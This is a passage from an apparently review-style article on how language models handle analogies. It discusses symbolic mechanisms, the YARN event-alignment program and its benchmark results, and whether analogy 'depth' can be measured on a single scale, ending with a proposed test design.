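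A model can also get the right answer without forming variables. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules. They trained some on data in which each token always played the same role, so a network could learn which tokens were A's and which were B's and ignore the pattern. These networks scored almost perfectly on ordinary test questions, but when Li and Webb replaced the activations for one role with those for the other, the answers rarely switched to the other rule. Networks with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens also failed once the tokens changed roles.

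More varied data made the networks learn the rule itself. With two rules and 100 tokens, swapping the roles changed 5 per cent of the answers, but with ten rules it changed 95 per cent. Even then, the networks developed only the first of the three kinds of head and applied the rule in another way. Extracting a rule and applying it are therefore separate abilities, at least in small networks. A high score on familiar material does not prove that a model has either.

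### Giving the alignment to another program

In YARN, a program by Khojasteh and colleagues, a language model describes each story and a separate, ordinary algorithm aligns the descriptions. Because the algorithm stays the same, changing the descriptions shows how much the result depends on them.

The language model first splits a story into short event phrases. It then restates them at four levels of abstraction. The table gives the first three levels for Johnny's story, with the event phrases shortened:

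| Event | Part of the plot | Value to the main character | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many projects | main event | struggle | tasks workload |
| Too little time for each | main event | struggle | time pressure |
| Stress | challenge | struggle | emotion stress |
| Continued hard work | action | effort | work dedication |
| All the work done | action | gain | tasks completion |
| The boss notices | conclusion | gain | work recognition |
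| The boss offers more pay | conclusion | gain | work reward |

The fourth level sums up each part of the plot in a phrase, such as "work overload" for the main event and "reward for dedication" for the conclusion.

The algorithm compares every pair of events from Johnny's story with every pair from a candidate, scoring how similar the matched phrases are by the cosine between their vectors. It starts from the highest-scoring match, adds others that keep the pairing one-to-one, and sums their scores. It then chooses the candidate with the higher total.

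Suppose the algorithm pairs Johnny's workload and reward with the start and end of the two candidate stories, about the woman who finds a new partner and the man whose boss refuses him a raise. With invented similarities, the scores might be:

| | Phrases at the start | Phrases at the end | Average | Labels at the start | Labels at the end | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman (right answer) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 (struggle, struggle) | 1.0 (gain, gain) | 0.7 |
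| Man (look-alike) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 (struggle, struggle) | 0.2 (gain, loss) | 0.6 |

The phrases alone favour the man, because both stories are about work. When labels are added for how good or bad each event is for the main character, the comparison favours the woman, because her story ends well and the man's does not.

Khojasteh and colleagues ran YARN with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on ARN's two-choice questions, where guessing gives 50 per cent. For comparison, the first two rows repeat the scores of the same models when they matched the events themselves:

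| | Qwen, near | Qwen, far | Llama, near | Llama, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, direct answer | 52% | 52% | 76% | 42% |
| Model alone, step-by-step reasoning | 79% | 42% | 75% | 41% |
| YARN, event phrases only | 67% | 24% | 66% | 20% |
| YARN, kind of event | 67% | 46% | 64% | 46% |
| YARN, kind of event and value | 63% | 47% | 62% | 45% |
| YARN, summaries of plot parts | 69% | 40% | 73% | 36% |

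Without abstraction, the algorithm usually chose the wrong story on far analogies because it was comparing wording. Describing the events more abstractly roughly doubled its score with the same alignment method. These results support the argument by Chalmers and colleagues that producing a good description is the hard part of analogy. The labels for value, which determined the answer in the invented example, made almost no difference to the real far analogies.

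Abstraction did not solve the problem, however. YARN's best score on far analogies in the table is 47 per cent, still below guessing. Descriptions too vague to contain any useful information would also raise a score of 24 per cent to about 50, because nothing in them would mislead the algorithm. The descriptions seem to have kept some useful content, since scores on near analogies stayed well above 50 per cent. But abstraction mostly removed the pull of surface resemblance, without enabling the program to recognise the far analogue. YARN also did no better overall than its underlying model, since on far analogies it beat Llama by four points but trailed Qwen's direct answers by five.

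The results were better on StoryAnalogy's four-way questions, where guessing gives 25 per cent. Abstraction raised YARN's score from 17 to 46 per cent with Qwen and from 16 to 45 per cent with Llama. On their own, Qwen scored at most 41 per cent and Llama at most 28 per cent.

Specific descriptions worked better for near analogies, and general ones for far analogies. On the hardest ARN questions, which have a far analogue and a look-alike, accuracy was still only about 41 per cent with the more general of two kinds of event description. When YARN reduced each whole story to one phrase, Qwen scored above chance in all four groups of questions, although a single phrase leaves nothing to align. Such a short summary suits ARN, whose answer key depends on a shared proverb, but the result is little evidence of whether a model can match a connected system of events.

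Khojasteh and colleagues found errors at every step of the process:

- **Extraction.** The model sometimes left out events, invented them or changed who did what. It turned "a neighbour had just graduated" into a worker graduating, for example.
- **Abstraction.** The model often stayed too close to the wording. It described the woman's anniversary as "relationship anniversary", which misses that it is a happy ending. It also confused causes and outcomes.
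- **Alignment.** The algorithm gave a high score to "reward for hard work" and "rejection after hard work" because most of the words match. It also could not handle analogies in which opposite events illustrate the same proverb.

They consider abstraction much harder for models than extraction, but they give examples of the errors without counting them. Another weakness is that the alignment formula adds up the scores without dividing by the number of matches, so a candidate with more events can win because it has more to match.

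YARN also describes each story separately, although the right description of the woman's anniversary depends on what it has to match. Khojasteh and colleagues suggest that a future version could describe both stories together, which is close to how Copycat works.

The evidence therefore makes abstraction a likely bottleneck in stories, but not the only one, and the studies of word pairs show that models can also represent a relation but fail to apply it. All of this evidence comes from open models, mostly small ones, because researchers cannot inspect the activations of the strongest commercial models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked ARN stories far better than the small models, and may fail at different steps or for different reasons. YARN does not need access to activations, so researchers could run it with descriptions written by a stronger model or by people. If the scores on far analogies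 rose sharply with human descriptions and the same algorithm, abstraction would be the main obstacle. If they stayed near 50 per cent, the problem would be in the alignment or the questions.

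## Whether depth is a single scale

Researchers have made analogy tests harder by adding steps to a rule, lengthening a story, choosing more distant subjects and adding misleading look-alikes, and they often call the result a deeper analogy. If depth were a single scale, how well a model handled one of these changes would predict how well it handled the others, and people and models would find the same items hard. The table compares the seven kinds of test. If a study graded its items by difficulty, an arrow points from the easy end to the hard end.

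| Test | What makes items harder | People | Early model | Newest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | Distance between the pairs | About 93%, with no reliable fall | GPT-3 (2020): 65% on SAT questions, where applicants got 57% | GPT-5-mini (March 2026): rated 0.18 of a point above people, out of seven |
| Letter strings | Generalisation steps, from none to three | 75% → 26% | GPT-4 (2024): 45% → 20% | GPT-5.4 (November 2026): 97–99%, with no steps |
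| Short stories (ARN) | A more distant right answer and a look-alike | 99% → 91% | GPT-4 (2023): 94% → 29% | GPT-5.2 (April 2026): 89% of pairs in the right order, on a ranking task |
| Long stories (AnaloBench) | Length, from 1 to 30 sentences | 96% → 73% | GPT-4 (2024): 89% → 61% | None |
| ARC grid puzzles | More complicated rules | 76% → 64% on two sets of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | Competition winners: 54% on ARC-AGI-1 (2024), 24% on ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | GPT-6.2 (November 2026): 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 |
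| Grid puzzles about everyday things (ARCANA) | Not graded | 58% | GPT 5.2 (2026): 17% of single answers | None since |
| Scientific processes (ParallelPARC) | Wrong answers with two events swapped | 100% → 96%, after training | GPT-4 (2024): 95.5% → 83.2% | None with an answer key |

None of these scales counts the layers of connected relations, which is what depth means in Gentner's theory. The test in the last row comes closest, because swapping the events changes which event leads to which, but it has only one such change and no further levels.

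The newest scores also provide little evidence about the hard end of each test. The letter-string scores cover only the easiest level, and the short-story scores pool near and far analogues. Only the ARC puzzles have current scores on both an easier and a harder set, and the best model is so close to 100 per cent on both that the difference between them is no longer very informative.

### A ladder from words to metaphors

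Wijesiriwardene, Wickramarachchi and colleagues (2023), in *ANALOGICAL*, tried to place many kinds of analogy on a single scale. They arranged thirteen data sets in six levels, using text length as a proxy for complexity.

| Level | What each pair contains | Average distance (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Word | Two related words, such as "afraid" and "terrified" | 0.11, 0.47 |
| | Two word pairs, from a Google collection and from the SAT | 0.92, 0.92 |
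| 2. Word and sentence | A crossword answer and its clue, such as "amen" and "famous last words" | 0.76 |
| | A word and its dictionary definition | 0.77 |
| 3. Syntactic | A sentence and a copy with a fifth of its words deleted, masked or reordered | 0.34, 0.54, 0.61 |
| 4. Negation | A sentence and its negation | 0.31 |
| 5. Entailment | A sentence and another that follows from it | 0.62 |
| 6. Metaphor | A proverb and a story that illustrates it | 0.63 |
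| | A quotation and an explanation of it | 0.78 |

The researchers tested eight models, including BERT and T5, by measuring distances between vectors rather than by asking questions. Each model turned both halves of a pair into vectors, and the researchers' preferred measure of how far apart these were was the Mahalanobis distance, √((A − B)ᵀ C⁻¹ (A − B)), where A and B are the two vectors and C describes how the numbers in the vectors vary together. Ordinary distance counts the same information twice when two of those numbers rise and fall together, and this formula corrects for that. The researchers averaged the distances over each data set and rescaled them so that every model has one data set at 0 and one at 1. A small distance counts as success, except for negations, where the two sentences should be far apart. The last column averages the published figures over the eight models.

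Wijesiriwardene and colleagues' distances don't support their conclusion that models find analogies harder at higher levels. The two largest distances are for the word pairs at the lowest level, and the average across data sets is 0.60 at level one, 0.76 at level two, 0.50 at level three, 0.62 at level five and 0.71 at level six. The researchers also cite a general upward trend in the best model's distance on each data set, but those distances are about 0.75 on the word pairs and no higher than 0.58 on any data set above level one.

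The ladder orders kinds of text, and a higher level doesn't always require matching a deeper relation. Deleting a fifth of the words in a sentence adds no relation to it. The researchers' example of an analogy between sentences, "I can speak two languages" and "I am bilingual", describes the same fact twice, so Gentner would call the two sentences literally similar. The SAT pairs on the bottom level require the solver to match a relation, and they were among the hardest for the models. Only the proverbs and their stories resemble a far analogy, and there the proverb states the lesson that the story illustrates.

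Vector distance is also the wrong way to score a far analogy, because the two halves should look unalike. On ARN's hardest questions, the closest vector nearly always belonged to the look-alike. T5 and RoBERTa likewise placed a sentence and its negation closer together than almost any other kind of pair, presumably because the two share nearly all their words.

### Changes that affect only the models

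A better way to compare the scales is by how much each change affects the scores of people and of a model. The figures below give these effects in percentage points.

| Change | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Letter strings: from no generalisation steps to three | −49 | −25 (GPT-4) |
| Long stories: from one sentence to about ten | −24 | −23 (GPT-4) |
| Letter strings: symbols in place of the Latin alphabet | +1 (adults), +5 (children) | −37 (GPT-4o) |
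| Digit matrices: missing cell moved | +5 | −33 (GPT-4) |
| Short stories: from the easiest group to the hardest | −7 | −65 (GPT-4) |

In the first two rows, people and models both did worse. The changes gave any solver more to keep track of or more reasonable answers to choose from, so the model's drop is weak evidence about whether it can abstract. In the first row, people's scores fell more than GPT-4's, partly because GPT-4 started lower and had less room to fall.

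The other three rows are more informative about abstraction, because they change details that a solver can ignore once it has found the relation. A child who understands "replace the last item with the next one" doesn't need to have seen the items before. If people score as well as they did before the change, the relation must still be possible to find, and a model whose score falls was relying at least partly on something else, such as a familiar sequence or the position of the gap.

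This inference can fail in two ways. The change may require some other skill that people have and the model lacks. For instance, OpenAI's o3 did far worse on ConceptARC when given pictures instead of numbers, partly because it misread them. Lewis and Mitchell guarded against this by testing GPT-4 separately on the skills their changes required. The test may also be so easy for people that it hides a real increase in difficulty, which is possible in ARN, where people scored above 90 per cent in every group. The opposite result, in which the model's score holds steady, is even weaker evidence because the model may have been trained on the changed version. The scrambled alphabet, for example, has been online since 2023.

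How much a change lowers scores also depends on the model. When Long and colleagues widened the interval between letters from one to two, GLM-5.3 lost 29 points, while GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B each lost less than two. Qwen scored about 35 points below GPT-5.4 at both intervals, so a low-scoring model does not always lose much when the problem changes.

### Which items are hard, and for whom

Average scores can hide disagreement about which items are hard. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) compares people, on 18 story problems, with a program that picks whichever candidate has the vector closest to the base story's. The program got 78 per cent right and people got 84.7 per cent, but the correlation between people's accuracy on a problem and the strength of the program's preference for the right answer was close to zero (−0.032). With only 18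 problems, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4. The program also only compares vectors, so a model that reasons about the stories might agree with people more. Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 and students struggled with many of the same letter-string problems.

Chen and colleagues found that the students' accuracy on ARCANA varied fairly little from one category of puzzle to another, while the models' accuracy varied much more. Some models matched or beat the students' average on puzzles that mainly require precise, small movements, but fell far behind them on animal shapes.

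Even four-word analogies can be hard in more than one way. Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors*, list three influences that psychologists have found in people:

- **Distance.** Going from blindness and sight to deafness and hearing is easier than going to poverty and money.
- **Abstractness.** Beijing and China share a factual relation, while loss and grief share an abstract one.
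- **Typicality.** Hot and cold are a more typical pair of opposites than hot and cool.

How typical a word pair is and how simple its relation is can vary independently, since "hot" and "cool" are an untypical pair with a simple relation. Kang and colleagues also tested open models on the 40 far analogies that Green and colleagues had written, and counted an answer as right if it was among a model's five most likely. GPT-2 got 22.5 per cent and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got 57.5 per cent. The models did 30 to 40 per cent worse than on easier analogies such as the one about deafness. People did better on the far analogies, but they only had to judge finished ones.

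That difference matters because producing an analogy and recognising one are different skills. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may recognise better word analogies than they can think of themselves. When models produce analogies, their weakness is a lack of variety. *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models for ten distinct and diverse analogies, and the answers fell into an average of only two clusters of meaning per model. A single score for depth would have to combine these skills, and nobody has shown that they improve together.

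### Ranking models by their likeness to people

Donvito and Lieto took a broader approach in May 2026. They compared language models with programs built on theories of analogy and metaphor, using the Minimal Cognitive Grid, a scheme that Lieto proposed in 2021 for judging how closely an artificial system resembles the mind. It has three criteria:

- **Structure** is the share of six mechanisms from psychological theories that the system implements. Four come from Gentner's theory: one-to-one pairing, role-for-role correspondence, systematicity and drawing new inferences about the target. The other two come from a theory that treats "my lawyer is a shark" as placing the lawyer in a category of vicious beings.
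- **Generality** is the range of human abilities the system covers. Sensing and moving count for half, and none of the systems can do either.
- **Performance match** is how closely the system's accuracy and errors resemble people's. The researchers also wanted to compare response times, but they lacked the data.

| | Structure (half the total) | Generality (a quarter) | Performance match (a quarter) | Total |
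|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogSketch | 0.606 | 0.125 | 0.923 | 0.565 |
| Structure-Mapping Engine | 0.606 | 0.063 | 0.923 | 0.549 |
| METCL, a metaphor generator | 0.407 | 0.125 | 0.714 | 0.413 |
| Language models | 0.109 | 0.500 | 0.578 | 0.324 |

Language models rank last because they score low on structure, for which Donvito and Lieto credit them only with drawing new inferences. If the three criteria count equally and sensing and moving make up only a fifth of the generality score, language models rank above METCL but still below the other two systems.

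The structure score depends heavily on a system's design. Donvito and Lieto give language models no points for systematicity, though they acknowledge that the evidence does not settle whether the models prefer connected relations. The ranking may therefore be a reasonable guide to which systems could help explain human thought, but it does not show how deep an analogy each can solve.

The performance scores also have problems. Flan-T5 scores 0.711 on StoryAnalogy, where its accuracy was 45 per cent, 41 points below people's. GPT-4 scores only 0.468 on AnaloBench's one-sentence stories, where its accuracy was 89.1 per cent, only seven points below people's. The researchers judged GPT-4's errors to be unlike people's, which halved its score, but they had no data on Flan-T5's errors and left that part out. On Raven's matrices, they mention that Llama's accuracy fell as the problems got more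 complex, as people's does, but still mark its errors as unlike people's. Marking them as similar would raise Llama's score from 0.436 to about 0.94, slightly above CogSketch's.

On AnaloBench, people's accuracy fell by 23 points as the stories grew from one sentence to thirty, and GPT-4's fell by 28, although Donvito and Lieto say that people show no comparable drop. The review also averages the three story lengths with StoryAnalogy, letter strings and Raven's matrices. This treats them all as interchangeable measures of one ability, which is the assumption in question.

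### What else moves the scores

Some differences between scores come from how researchers ran the tests. In ARCANA, for example, the models had twelve attempts at each puzzle, while each student had one. Reasoning effort can affect scores more than the change a test is meant to measure. Raising GPT-5.4's effort from low to high added almost ten points on the scrambled alphabet, more than five times the points it lost when the interval widened. Comparing response times can't replace controlling effort, since GLM-5.3 was the slowest of the five models, at 64 seconds per problem, and also the least accurate. Memory settings also affect scores, as OpenAI found on ARC-AGI-3.

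Other differences come from the items. Some solvers fail because they don't know the base, and Chen and colleagues point out that the same people might do well with more familiar material. A solver can also get the right answer without drawing an analogy, for example by choosing the less similar story on ARN's hardest questions.

The age of the models tested affects almost every comparison. The results that best separate distance, resemblance and length come from models of 2023 and 2024, and the review's evidence on language models also stops at GPT-4o. McGovern and colleagues report newer scores, but these do not separate near analogies from far ones.

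### How to isolate depth

A clean test would change only the number of layers of relations in the analogy. Falkenhainer and colleagues' measure of order can be used to count these layers, since it rises by one with each.

Suppose the base is "When the pump fails, the tank overheats, unless a valve opens." The right answer is "The manager's illness ruins the rehearsals, though a deputy can prevent that." The wrong answers below, invented for illustration, each go wrong at a different order:

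| First order that fails to match | Wrong answer | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manager's praise improves the rehearsals, though a deputy can prevent that. | The events |
| 2 | Ruined rehearsals make the manager ill, though a deputy can prevent that. | The direction of the cause |
| 3 | The manager's illness ruins the rehearsals, but only with a deputy's help. | The deputy's effect on the cause |

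All the answers have the same characters and setting and are about the same length, so none resembles the pump much more than the others. A solver that matches only events can reject the first wrong answer but not the second. If it also matches causes, it can reject the second as well, but not the third.

The test writer would then repeat each level with a base from the theatre to make a near analogy, and with look-alikes among the answers. This would separate the effect of an extra layer from the effects of distance and resemblance. Simple programs that choose the most similar, least similar or longest answer should score at chance on every level.

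People and models should get the same questions, the same number of attempts and the same chance to work through them, and testers should report the models' results at several effort settings. Separate questions should check that each solver knows the base and can say what causes what in each sentence alone. Without these checks, a solver that misread a sentence would seem to have failed to make the analogy. New items, kept off the internet until after testing, would rule out memory. Asking solvers to explain their choices, as Beger and colleagues did with grid puzzles, would help catch right answers that come from the wrong rule.

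More layers won't necessarily lower scores, because connected relations can make a mapping easier to find, as they did for eight-year-olds. A test on which accuracy rose with the number of layers could still be measuring depth correctly, since depth and difficulty can differ. If depth is a single scale, an extra layer should have about the same effect in near and far analogies, and people and models should largely agree on which items are hard. If the effect of a layer changed sharply with distance, a single depth score would be misleading.
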